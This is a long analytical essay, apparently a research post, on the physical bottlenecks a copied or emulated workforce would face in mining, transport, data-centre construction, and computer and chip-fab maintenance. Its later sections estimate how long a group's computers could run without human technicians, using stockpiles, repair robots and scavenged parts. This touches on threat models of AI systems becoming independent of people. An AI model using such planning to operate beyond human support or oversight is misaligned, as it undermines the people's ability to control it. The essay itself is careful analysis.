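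The comparison is rough because the department changed its method. It used to count people, but now it adds up hours and treats every 2,000 as one worker. If Fortescue's roster means twelve-hour shifts, a technician works about 2,340 hours a year before holidays and would count as 1.17 workers. If everyone had worked those hours in 2024–25, the actual number of people would have been about 56,000, and each would have produced about 15,400 tonnes, 9 percent more than in 2010. But the count leaves out staff in offices away from the mines, so moving a job to the Perth control room raises the measured output per worker without saving any labour.

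Construction also distorts the employment totals. The department attributed the high employment of 2013–14 to a building boom and expected numbers to fall when the projects were finished. Building never stops, though, because pits run out of ore and companies open new ones. Rio's output fell in 2024–25 partly because ore was running low at two mines and the company was moving to a new one. The totals also cover ports, railways and catering, so they don't show the effect of the trucks alone. Still, they make it very hard to believe that driverless haulage has removed most of the human work in iron ore.

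Rio Tinto's new Gudai-Darri mine, which was designed for automation, can produce 43 million tonnes a year with about 600 permanent roles, according to Mining Magazine's *Rio Tinto opens Australia's most technologically advanced mine*. That is about 72,000 tonnes per role, more than five times the state average, though the state average includes builders, port workers and others who may not be among the 600.

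Building Gudai-Darri took more than 14 million hours of work, according to Rio Tinto's *First ore delivered at Gudai-Darri iron ore mine in the Pilbara*. At 2,000 hours a year each, 600 people would need nearly twelve years to do that much work. Rio expects the mine to last for more than 40 years, so construction adds about 30 percent to the labour needed to run it. Construction would matter much more to a small group that wants to expand quickly, because the group would have to finish it before getting any ore.

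Companies and their critics disagree about how many jobs the trucks removed. Rio told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation, while the OECD reports that converting the trucks at two of Rio's mines cut about 200 jobs. Both could be true, because Rio moved drivers into the control room, onto excavators or to manual trucks at other sites. A rough calculation for Greater Nammuldi fits the OECD's figure fairly well. Fifty trucks running day and night would need about a hundred drivers on site, so the mine, which now has 400 people on site, might have had 500 without automation.

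### Desks, cabs and hands

An emulation could take over a control-room job in Perth on its first day, because that work is already remote. It could also do many jobs that still require a person in a cab. An excavator driver looks through a window and moves levers, so if engineers fitted cameras and electronic controls, an emulated driver could do the same work remotely. Komatsu and Caterpillar are developing unstaffed excavators, loaders and dozers, but an emulated workforce could start with remote controls and skip much of the software that lets these machines work by themselves.

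If a third of the 400 people at Greater Nammuldi work in cabs, driverless vehicles would reduce the workforce to about 270, and the site would then need fewer cooks and cleaners. The remaining people mostly work with their hands. Fitters have to undo a seized bolt, find a leak under the mud or drag a hose to a truck that has stopped in the wrong place. To do these jobs, robots would need hands and reliability that teleoperation experiments have not yet shown. Driverless operation hardly reduces this work either. The OECD cites an estimate that it lowers maintenance costs by up to 8 percent.

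### Syama and Yimin

Underground mines have proved harder to automate. Resolute Mining (2018) announced that autonomous machines would bring "substantially lower average mining costs" at Syama, its gold mine in Mali. Mining Weekly's *Sandvik, Resolute gear up for the fully automated Syama gold mine* described the mine as the first of its type designed for full automation. Syama uses sublevel caving, in which miners blast the ore from tunnels at several depths and loaders collect the broken rock as it falls. Machines were to do everything from clearing the rock to hauling it away, according to Mining Technology.

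The mine opened in December 2018, and Mining Magazine's *Syama's automation surge* later reported that its trucks were carrying ore and waste to the surface without drivers. Loading was more difficult, because every heap of broken rock is different and the bucket has to be guided into each one. Resolute's project director, John Wheeler, said that automatic digging was about 70 percent effective, up from 40 percent at the start. When the company introduced wireless detonators, which spare workers some trips into dangerous areas, Sub-Sahara Mining's *Resolute adopts Orica wireless blasting software at Syama* still described the automated mine as a goal.

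Syama was a real advance, and IGF's *Automation and Water-Saving Technologies* notes that the new mine created very few jobs at the rock face. But the mine fell short of its plan to be fully automated. Emulations would be well suited to closing that gap. If 70 percent effective means the loader fails on three scoops in ten, an emulated operator could take the controls for those three. A jammed bucket or a collapsed tunnel roof would still need someone underground.

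Other underground mines are further behind. In a supplier's presentation about driverless trucks at the Granny Smith gold mine in Western Australia, Wimal (2025) lists ten or more trucks as a near-term aim and a fully autonomous decline (the sloping tunnel to the surface) as a long-term one. Li Binghao, a mining technology researcher whom Evans interviewed, expects underground mines to stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future.

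China's largest showpiece is the Yimin surface coal mine in Inner Mongolia, where its owner, the energy company China Huaneng, put 100 driverless electric trucks to work in May 2025. Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet of 100 5G-A connected* (2025) says the trucks can withstand extreme cold, dust and storms. More than a year later, the trade-press article *Mining Without Drivers* described the fleet as a success. Most of these accounts come from companies with something to sell, but Evans cites a count of more than 3,800 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2025, with China ahead of Australia, so Yimin is not an isolated case.

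Each Yimin truck carries 90 tonnes, according to China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025), less than a third of the load of a truck at Greater Nammuldi. A human driver costs as much in a small truck as in a large one, which is one reason mines bought very large trucks. Without drivers, smaller trucks make more sense, and a mine loses less when one breaks down. But Yimin's 100 trucks together carry 9,000 tonnes per trip, compared with 15,000 for 50 of Rio's, and Yimin has twice as many trucks to wash, repair and fit with tyres. Copied drivers would make extra vehicles just as attractive, and the group would have to find mechanics for all of them.

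### Taxis and lorries on public roads

On public roads outside the mine, nobody can make every cyclist carry a GPS unit. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has spent much of its history on the unusual cases that result. In his debate with Cotra, Lee recalls that about ten years earlier Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly. Observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent, which means cutting failures from one case in 100 to one in 10,000.

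A copied workforce could have skipped most of those ten years. An emulated taxi driver would already understand what a police officer's wave means and why a ball rolling into the road is a warning. The car would need cameras, electronic controls and either a powerful computer on board or a fast link to one. Driving is probably the clearest case in which an emulated mind would remove the main obstacle to automating a physical job.

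It would not remove the later obstacles. Lee expects that even with working technology, Waymo will take years to make most taxis driverless, because it has to build cars and get permission to run them. It had about 3,000 cars at the end of 2025, fewer than the number of driverless mine trucks worldwide. Each car also returns to a depot where people clean the seats, plug it in, wipe its sensors and repair it.

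Remote staff help driverless cars when the software's confidence is low. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars blocked junctions. Copies would be well suited to such an emergency, because their owner could run a thousand extra operators for just an hour, provided it had spare computers and the mobile network stayed up.

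But copies could not shut a car door that a passenger has left open. A Waymo car will not drive away with a door open, and in Atlanta the company has paid food-delivery drivers to go and shut it. Powered doors avoid this problem, but passengers may also leave vomit on the seat or a scarf caught in the seat belt, and engineers are unlikely to design a separate machine for each of these.

Motorway driving is easier for driverless lorries, but there is more work to do at either end of the trip. In 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer asked for one. A human lorry driver also checks the brakes and tyres, secures the load, refuels, opens the trailer and sets out warning triangles after a breakdown. A company that runs driverless lorries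 between its own depots can give these jobs to depot staff, but they won't be there if a tyre bursts on the road.

### Warehouses and ports

Warehouse owners, like mine owners, can rebuild the whole site around their machines. In the most common arrangement, low wheeled robots slide under shelves and carry them to people at fixed stations. The robots work on a flat, fenced floor, and a person who wants to enter has to stop them first. Amazon put its millionth robot to work in mid-2025, when it employed about one and a half million people. People still picked single items out of crowded bins, unpacked badly stacked trailers, packed awkward shapes and cleared jams.

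An emulation could supervise traffic on the warehouse floor and work out what was printed on a torn label. Picking and packing would need a robot arm with a good enough hand, and speed would matter because the work is constant. A slow robot might be enough to clear jams if it could reach them.

Ports divide work between machines and people in a similar way. At an automated container terminal, driverless vehicles and cranes move standard steel containers around a fenced yard, and crane operators can work from an office. Dockworkers still board the ship to fasten containers with steel rods. They also remove the locks that hold the containers together, plug in refrigerated containers and repair the cranes. Rusty locks and damaged container corners make some of this manual work irregular.

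Iron ore is easier to handle than almost anything that arrives in a container. Machines can dump it, scoop it and pour it onto a conveyor belt, and small spills do little harm. This makes the Pilbara a favourable case for automation. A group that needed replacement pumps, bearings and circuit boards would have to pack and unload thousands of different items without breaking them.

### Why the last jobs are physical and scattered

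Automation tends to take the frequent jobs first, because a company can spread the cost of a machine over millions of repetitions. The remaining tasks each come up rarely. Pulling a wire out of a wheel, digging a truck out of mud and replacing a cracked camera mount might each happen once a month at a site. One person with a toolbox can do all three, so there is little reason to build a machine for any of them. A general-purpose robot could in principle do the same, but only if it were good at a very wide range of jobs.

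The number of helpers the machines need then depends on how far the helpers must travel. Suppose that each driverless truck needs one call with 20 minutes of hands-on help for every 100 hours it runs. In a mine where the technician is ten minutes away, a call takes 40 minutes including travel both ways, so one technician on duty can keep up with 150 trucks. On a long road where help is two hours away, a call takes four hours and 20 minutes, and the same technician can look after only 23. The road trucks need more than six times as many helpers, even though they are just as reliable.

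Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile. Even if a machine does 99 percent of the work there, someone still has to be on site for the other 1 percent. He also cites workers who climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. Such jobs are a large part of why he expects an AI-run civilisation to need so many people. His argument is about AI, but it also applies to emulations because the work has to be done in a particular place, whoever does the thinking.

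The value of the load matters too. Lee suspects thin margins are part of the reason Starship's delivery robots have spread so slowly, even though they worked well years ago. A robot that delivers one lunch earns very little, so one mechanic's visit can wipe out the profit from many trips. By contrast, a 300-tonne load of iron ore was worth about US$30,000 at the average price in 2024–25, so a mine can easily afford to keep a technician on standby.

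A small group might not care whether lunch deliveries made a profit, but it would still need a mechanic to repair the vehicles. It could reduce that need by using a few large sites, buying identical vehicles and keeping them off public roads. It could also send a general-purpose robot with each vehicle, switched off until something went wrong, when an emulated mechanic could start controlling it within seconds. At Cotra's figure of about 10,000 humanoids a year, giving one to each of the world's driverless mine trucks would use up more than a third of a year's production. A humanoid of ordinary height would also struggle to change the trucks' tyres, which are taller than it is.

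## Building data centres and power plants

The Gudai-Darri mine took 14 million hours of work to build. The data centre campus that Crusoe is developing outside Abilene, Texas, as part of OpenAI's Stargate project has taken nearly 20 million. A copied workforce would run on computers in campuses like this one. Once the existing computers were full, it could grow only as fast as people or robots built more.

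### Nine thousand workers at Abilene

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the construction of the eight-building campus from satellite images, company statements and filings. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was fully operational 16 months later. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings were running by the start of November 2026. The computers draw 824 megawatts, and the campus cost about $31 billion including the chips. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes thousands of people working around the clock on the first two buildings, which went up faster than any others Cleanview had measured.

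The job needed many more people than the developer expected. In March 2025, Crusoe had about 2,000 people on site and forecast a peak of nearly 5,000 (Crusoe, 2025). That September, Oracle (2025) reported more than 6,400 workers a day. Souders (2026), an Oracle executive, put the peak at up to 9,000 in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*.

Epoch estimates that the campus has the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, so each H100's worth of computing took about 20 hours of work on site. Nobody knows how many such chips a human emulation would need. Housing an emulation would take half a week of a builder's time if it needed a single chip, or a year if it needed a hundred. These figures exclude the work of making the chips, steel and turbines elsewhere.

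Electricians made up a large part of the workforce. In late July 2025, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, the electrical contractor Rosendin had more than 1,200 of the 2,785 people on site. Southland Brandt, which installs pipes and cooling, expected to have more than 900. The lead contractor, DPR, poured concrete and fitted drywall and doors with its own crews, and about 90 subcontractors did the rest. The interior of Building 7 was expected to cost more than its shell. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) estimates the shell at $292 million, and the department's page for the interior gives $384 million.

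Rosendin told ENR that it had not struggled to fill its crews. It brought in workers from 37 states, and its workforce peaked at about 1,800, according to the trade publication ACP. Other employers in the area ran short of workers. Scotty Wristen, an Abilene electrician who pays $20 an hour, told The Texas Tribune that he had lost five workers to data centres paying $35 plus overtime and living expenses. A local builder said his houses now took two months longer to build.

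By November 2026 the gap had widened. *Data Center Labor Shortage* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, were leaving for sites that paid at least three times as much. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) reports a survey that found data centres were also drawing skilled workers away from other projects in Georgia. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) describes rising wages for the skilled trades and higher costs for homes and businesses.

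Data centre owners can afford these wages because labour is a small part of what they spend. Even at $100 an hour, 20 million hours would cost $2 billion, about 6 percent of the cost of the campus. A small, rich group could also outbid local builders, but only for a few sites at once. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, and forty projects with crews the size of Rosendin's would need roughly that many. New electricians need years of apprenticeship. A later section considers whether expert coaching could shorten it.

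### What machines did alone by 2026

Construction automation has advanced furthest in earthworks. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, led by former Waymo engineers, began running excavators with nobody in the cab after a year of supervised tests. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists three sites in Texas and Nevada. A site manager sets the plan, the excavator clears ground and makes the rough cuts for foundations, and its software contacts a person if it gets stuck. Construction Dive reports that the machines stop if anyone comes too close and work alone only in approved conditions. Bedrock had not yet extended them to night work.

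The best figure for their output comes from a 130-acre factory project. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that the excavators loaded 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock into trucks with human drivers. Somebody was probably still supervising from the cab, because the project isn't one of the three sites that Oitzman lists. For comparison, one of those three sites requires moving 1.2 million cubic yards. Bedrock says that people take about five years to master an excavator, and copies of an experienced operator would skip that delay.

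After the earthworks, people did nearly everything. ENR's account of Abilene mentions no robots. Crews put up the steel frames and hung 672 insulated wall panels on each of the first two buildings, at 15 to 20 panels a day. They enclosed each building in less than eight weeks, partly because the designers used only four types of panel.

Robots have begun drilling the floors of data halls, the large rooms that hold the computers. Workers need thousands of holes in the concrete to bolt down the computer racks. *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026) describes a wheeled robot from DEWALT and August Robotics that reads the building plans, finds the spot for each hole and drills it. Four of these robots take seven to nine days to do a job that takes people eight or nine weeks, and the cost per hole falls from more than $60 to about $20. By January 2026, 12 robots had drilled 108,000 holes. *DEWALT®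 Unveils the World’s First Downward Drilling, Fleet-Capable Robot* (August Robotics, 2026) claims that the robots saved one technology company 80 weeks, presumably in total across many floors.

The companies also say that the robots freed 21,000 hours of labour in six months. That is 1,750 hours per robot, or nearly two full-time workers each, which is very good for a new machine. The total is about a thousandth of the hours worked at Abilene. The robots don't pull cables, fit conduit or connect switchgear, which presumably take up far more of an electrician's time than drilling holes in the floor.

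Cooling and testing were mostly manual too, though testing is the stage where emulations could help most. From above, Building 1 looked nearly finished in late June 2025, but Epoch thinks it took another three months to become fully operational, while crews completed the interior, installed the computers and got everything working together. Engineers can run many of the tests and read the results from anywhere, so emulated engineers could do much of the testing at once, but a person would still have to tighten any pipe joint that leaked.

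The 200-megawatt substation near the Abilene site was too small for its eight buildings, so Crusoe also added a 340-megawatt gas plant. According to Cleanview, Stargate's developers are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation across their sites.

The construction robots with the best performance data in the power industry install solar panels. In March 2026 Maximo, a company that the American utility AES incubated, finished installing 100 megawatts of panels with four robots at Bellefield in California. PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that each robot placed 400 to 500 panels per shift, and more than one a minute at its peak. The panels weigh 75 to 100 pounds, and people normally lift them overhead all day. Crews with robots installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual output in the region.

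A robot that installs one panel a minute installs 60 an hour, so a rate of 24 panels per person per hour means two or three people working with each robot. Robotics and Automation News (2026) confirms that the robots worked alongside skilled union technicians. So the robots roughly halved the labour for this task. Oitzman reports that Maximo was building only about 15 percent of Bellefield's second phase.

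Placing solar panels for a data centre would take few robots. Abilene's computers would need about 3,300 megawatts of panels if the panels average a quarter of their rated output. Maximo recorded 180,000 installation cycles at Bellefield. If each cycle placed one panel, forty robots and about a hundred people working one shift a day could place all 3,300 megawatts in roughly a year. Other crews would have to drive the posts, mount the frames, connect the cables and install enough batteries for the night. Maximo's chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, expects builders to need a different type of robot for each process they automate, and thinks a contractor could not start working with ten robot suppliers at once, though coordinating suppliers is work that would suit a copied workforce.

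### Changing sites and crowded rooms

The excavators, drills and panel installers each repeat one operation in an open space. Few other jobs on a building site are like that. Unlike a mine truck's route, a building site changes every day, and by the time a robot works well there, the building may be finished. The next site has different soil, slopes and weather.

Construction also happens in a fixed order. Crews can't pour a foundation until the earthworks are done, or bolt down a rack until there is a floor. A specialised machine is therefore idle most of the time unless it can be used at many similar sites. At Abilene, each data hall took about ten months from start to power-up. Drilling robots might be busy for eight days of that, so a single hall would leave them idle 97 percent of the time. But the campus has 32 nearly identical halls, enough that they could keep four robots busy for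 most of a year.

Indoor work takes place around other people. Crews at Abilene leapfrogged each other from hall to hall, with several trades working at the same time. An excavator that stops whenever someone comes close can still get a lot done in a field, but a robot with the same rule would hardly move in a busy corridor. Even on a well-run site, people work next to heavy objects that can fall on them. TIME (2026) found federal safety reports of three workers at Abilene who fractured their legs in 2025, including one crushed by 1,400 pounds of glass panels. Souders disputes TIME's picture of the site and puts its injury rate at about two and a half times lower than the industry benchmark.

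If a group had no human workers, its robots could move at full speed without endangering anyone, and an accident that crushed a robot would only cost money. The robots could still block each other's way or drop a panel on a finished cable tray. The hardest period would be the transition, when robots and people had to share the same rooms.

### Moving the work into factories

Binder proposes redesigning the work for machines to address such difficulties. The closest existing practice in construction is prefabrication, in which workers assemble large pieces of a building in a factory and a crane sets them in place.

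Prefabrication is already common in data centres. At Abilene, Rosendin produced 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure through a subsidiary that makes modular power equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that nearly every operator now uses some form of electrical skid, a steel frame that arrives with its equipment already mounted and wired. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis* gives the firm's estimate that modular methods cut construction time by about 36 percent and cost per megawatt by about 8 percent. Factory-built modules also solve the "coordination nightmare" of several contractors sharing a small space, according to w.media's *The prefabrication revolution in data centers*.

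Amazon's Project Houdini goes further by delivering sections of a data hall with racks, cabling, lighting and fire systems already installed. According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained, this would cut the time before servers go in from about 15 weeks to two or three. The Times of India's *Amazon plans to do an ‘impossible’ in data centers* says the conventional method takes up to 80,000 hours of labour per hall. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026) reports that Houdini would eliminate up to 50,000 hours of on-site work by electricians per data centre. These were Amazon's own projections, made before the system was ready.

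If both numbers refer to the same size of building, Houdini would remove more than half of the site work of fitting out a hall. But Abilene's 20 million hours, which also cover the shells and the rest of the campus, come to about 625,000 for each of its 32 halls. If Amazon's halls are roughly similar, saving 50,000 hours would cut the total by less than a tenth.

These figures also count the hours saved on site without subtracting the hours added in the factory, where somebody still has to wire each skid. For a group with mediocre robots, the main advantage of factory assembly is that robots can work much more easily in a factory. Each skid can arrive in the same position, out of the rain, and the robot can already have the right tool on its arm. Digging trenches, pouring foundations, guiding modules off a crane and joining them together all remain outdoor work, and a badly fitting joint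 may still need skilled hands.

### Where expert copies would save time

Design was already fast at Abilene. The main contractors first met to sketch the project in March 2024. DPR's engineering subsidiary had two weeks to produce designs good enough for ordering steel and less than six weeks to finish the detailed models. Land clearing began at the end of May. Full operation came eighteen months after the first meeting. If ten thousand emulated engineers had done all the preparatory design in an afternoon, the first building would have opened at most about three months sooner.

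Emulated experts would probably have saved more time after construction started. When the team had to swap some equipment, it faced a possible delay of 154 days, which 84 office staff from several companies cut to 28 days by reworking the plans. A contractor can rarely spare 84 people for one problem, but a copied workforce could assign that many to every problem on the day it appeared.

Copies could also take over much of the supervision. Rosendin committed 180 supervisors to Abilene, and Southland Brandt expected to need about 200. The contractors carried out more than 14,000 safety inspections. An emulated inspector could watch the video from a worker's helmet camera all day and notice a loose fitting before a panel covered it. If the fitting was already covered, someone would have to remove the panel to inspect it.

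Permits require paperwork, which copies could complete overnight, but they also depend on other people's decisions. Abilene's city government approved the project quickly. Epoch AI reviewed all the Stargate sites and listed obstacles including a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, local opposition in Michigan, and the difficulty of financing and obtaining so much equipment. More engineers would not change a town's vote, and they would not speed up the delivery of a turbine unless they could also speed up the factory that builds it.

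Copies might help most by redesigning the buildings. At Abilene, designers made the work easier by using only four types of wall panel and two styles of underground rack for electrical conduit. An ordinary firm stops simplifying when the extra design work costs more than the labour it saves. If engineers were almost free, a group could spend a million hours working out how to join every pipe and cable with connectors that a clumsy robot could push together, then use the same design at every site. It would have to build the first few sites with the robots and people it already had, and learn from those sites which connectors leaked.

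## Keeping chips, electricity and computers running

Running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one, and emulated experts could do much of the work remotely. The remaining jobs are physical, such as swapping failed parts, cleaning connectors, servicing pumps and refuelling generators. If the people who do them stopped coming, the emulated workforce would keep running only until something essential broke that software could not fix.

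How soon that happened would depend on who stopped working. If only the group's own technicians stopped, the electricity grid would still work and suppliers would still deliver parts. If the suppliers' workers stopped too, the group would probably have trouble first with power and cooling, then with repairs and spare parts, and only after some years with the supply of new chips.

### Power and cooling

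A data centre that loses its grid connection usually runs on batteries for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The fuel on site typically lasts a day or two. After that, the group needs power from its own stations or somebody else's. A nuclear station employs hundreds of people and a gas plant perhaps a few dozen, while a solar farm can go for days with nobody on site. The gas plant also needs a pipeline, and other people to maintain the wells and compressors that supply it. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, so estimates of days or weeks are guesswork.

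Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for fuel. The Abilene campus draws about 824 watts for each H100's worth of computing, so an emulation that needed one H100 could run on about eight ordinary panels and a battery. One that needed a hundred would take about 800 panels. Panels need someone to wash off the dust but can work for 30 years, while batteries and power electronics wear out sooner.

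Cooling can fail much faster. Suppose a loop holding ten tonnes of water cools computers that draw a megawatt. If the chillers stop, the water warms by a degree every 42 seconds, so a safety margin of 20 degrees lasts 14 minutes. The computers then have to shut down, though most should restart once the cooling works again.

Spare pumps help a great deal, but only if somebody repairs the broken ones. A hall might have three pumps and need two, with each pump failing on average once in five years. If a technician fixes every failure within two days, the hall will run for about 760 years on average before two pumps are out at once. With no repairs, that happens after about four years. If a site depends on ten such sets of pumps and nobody repairs them, there is an even chance that at least one set will fail within about ten months. Real sites would do worse, because a leak or a faulty batch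 of parts can stop several pumps together.

Records from Delta, an American research computer, show how much depends on shared equipment. Delta has 1,168 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists eight system-wide outages over about two and a half years. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Individual GPUs failed often, but none caused a system-wide outage.

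### How often AI computers fail

AI training clusters are probably the closest existing match for the computers a copied workforce would run on. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and that hardware caused 78 percent of them. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure every 18 minutes.

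Most interruptions on the smaller job were much less serious than the loss of a server. If each one had destroyed a server, half the servers would have been destroyed within ten months. Some interruptions came from software bugs or needed only a reboot, and one bad machine could cause several. Meta traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations to seven machines. GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions, at 23 percent. Cooling caused 2 of the 678 interruptions, but Meta had people to maintain the cooling.

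*Leto* (2026) cites two figures for how often a restart is enough to fix a failure. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 23 percent of failures across 19 large jobs. In a study of a 256-GPU system, the share was 73 percent. Many of the other failures need only a hardware reset, which an engineer can often order remotely, so the share that needs hands-on repair is smaller than the share that a restart doesn't fix.

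For a group without technicians, the important number is how many machines fail permanently. If 5 percent of the working machines fail each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is 0.95 to the power t. That leaves half after about 13.5 years and about a fifth after 30.

Some published failure rates are much higher than 5 percent. *GATE* (2025) cites a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, although later replacements did better. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. The table treats every failure as permanent and assumes a constant failure rate, so its estimates are pessimistic, particularly for IBM's machines.

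| Failure rate | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | 13.5 years |
| 2 percent a month (IBM, low) | 2.9 years |
| One failure per 2.8 years (Titan) | 1.9 years |
| 5 percent a month (IBM, high) | 1.1 years |

Careful use might lengthen these times. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compares two Meta clusters built to the same design. One had 6.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers and the other had 2.3, and technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in the first. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may explain the difference. A group trying to make its hardware last could therefore run its emulations slowly and keep the chips cool, although the comparison doesn't show how many years that would add.

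In the same study, jobs that used eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, while jobs that used 1,024 ran for 7.9 hours. A copy spread over a thousand chips might crash three times a day. It could restart from its latest saved state, but it would lose whatever it had learned since. A failure in one copy's hardware would leave all the other copies running, whereas a training job stops when any of its machines fails.

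### Technicians and repair robots

Software already does most of the work of finding faulty machines. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, Meta's diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. Emulated engineers could investigate the rest. Repairing the machine takes longer. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips in which software restarted most jobs automatically, but repair time depended mainly on when the outside vendor could service the machine.

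Much of the physical work involves network connections. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how Microsoft technicians repair a faulty optical link. They first unplug the transceiver, the device that converts electrical signals into light, and plug it back in after a few seconds, which works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the ends of the fibres and inspect each for dirt. One cable may contain eight or more fibres. Next they replace the transceiver and then the cable, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks. As a last resort, they replace the network card or switch. Most repairs take days, and urgent ones take hours.

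Hong and colleagues built robots for the early steps. An arm with a narrow gripper slides between the cables and pulls out a transceiver, and a second machine cleans it. The second machine can inspect eight fibre ends in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person. The whole operation takes a few minutes, and the robot signals for human help if it can't get the part clean. The robots did not lay new fibre. The biggest difficulties were the crowded cables and the variety of parts, since a large data centre may use tens of transceiver designs with different shapes and stiffness.

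Human hands are not well suited to this work. Technicians struggle to get a finger between the cables, and moving one cable can disturb the links next to it. Hong and colleagues therefore prefer small specialised robots to humanoids, which they consider unsuitable for most data centre tasks. In 2024 they thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away. Microsoft has since described robots that install fibre as well as clean it.

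By August 2026 Meta was testing robots from three suppliers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists their jobs as swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment. tbreak, which draws on the same WIRED report, reports that two-armed robots had been practising cabling in Iowa since June 2025. One worker estimated that a robot that mastered cable swaps might take over up to four-fifths of the work in some jobs. But the robots were slower than technicians and had trouble with cables on the floor, and people had to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. Meta was also trying out an inventory robot for inspections, but its camera couldn't tell red warning lights from green ones.

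An emulated technician could operate the same machines and would diagnose faults better than their software does. She could also tell a robot to press a switch it didn't recognise. She still couldn't open the door unless someone had fitted a motor to it or given the robot a suitable arm.

A few slow robots could handle the volume of work. If 5 percent of 10,000 servers fail each year, about ten need replacing each week. If each swap takes a person two hours, a robot working at a sixth of human speed would need 120 hours a week, so one robot running twenty hours a day could do them all. At Meta's rate, the same servers would also have 23 interruptions a day. If six of those needed half an hour of human work each, a second robot could handle them. The robots would have more difficulty fixing pumps, breakers, doors and each other, because each of those jobs may come up only once a year.

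Network switches inside a data centre are a smaller worry. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba showing that 0.051 percent of the switches that connect servers had critical errors or crashes in a month, or about one in 160 over a year. Connections between sites are harder to maintain. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that Facebook's software repaired many network faults automatically, but broken fibre between data centres needed a crew at the break, which could be in the middle of the Atlantic. A group that kept all its copies at one site would avoid that problem, but a single fire could destroy them all.

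### Stockpiles and scavenged parts

A stock of spare machines can replace failed ones for years. If 5 percent of 10,000 servers fail each year, 5,000 spares will keep the full number running for ten years, provided the spares don't deteriorate in storage. The group would also need pumps, batteries, filters, coolant and robot parts, and would have to guess which would run out first. Ordinary operators keep much smaller reserves because they expect repairs. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large system would need between 5 and 20 percent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures like Delta's.

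Broken machines can also supply parts. A technician can make one working server from two broken ones, for example by taking the power supply from a server with dead memory and putting it in a server whose power supply has failed. This delays the decline in computing power but requires more manual work than swapping a whole machine. It doesn't help when the same part fails in every server.

Designers of orbital data centres have to plan for maintenance without technicians on site. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) sets out a plan for one megawatt of equipment that includes 2 to 2.5 tonnes of replacement units for the most common repairs and a reserve computing module with a tenth of the cluster's capacity. Standard cartridges and connectors would let dedicated machines and teleoperated robots do routine servicing. The plan depends on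 robots that can rescue other robots, which nobody has yet developed for the purpose, and on visiting spacecraft that bring heavy tools and replace worn-out robots. A group could copy the cartridges and the reserve module on the ground, where weight hardly matters, but it too would need deliveries once its stores ran out.

### How people keep chip factories running

Stockpiles only postpone the need for new chips. In a modern chip factory, or fab, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, which load the wafers themselves. There may be very few people on the factory floor, and they mostly maintain, calibrate and repair the equipment. They replace worn parts, clean the chambers where gases etch the wafers, and run test wafers until the results are right again. Field engineers employed by the machines' manufacturers often do the most specialised repairs,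 so a group that took over a fab and its staff might still lack the people who could fix its most complicated machines.

Figures for how many people do each task are hard to find. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee says that automating fabs would save the salaries of thousands of workers, but neither breaks that number down by task. Cotra would like someone to find out how much of its physical work TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, has automated. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine tasks, and that people are there, including on the night shift, because sometimes somebody who knows a machine well has to fix it.

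A crew that understood nearly everything about a chip factory could still produce almost no usable chips, because small mistakes add up over many steps. An advanced chip goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, about 37 percent of wafers would come through undamaged. If each succeeded 99 percent of the time, only about one in 23,000 would.

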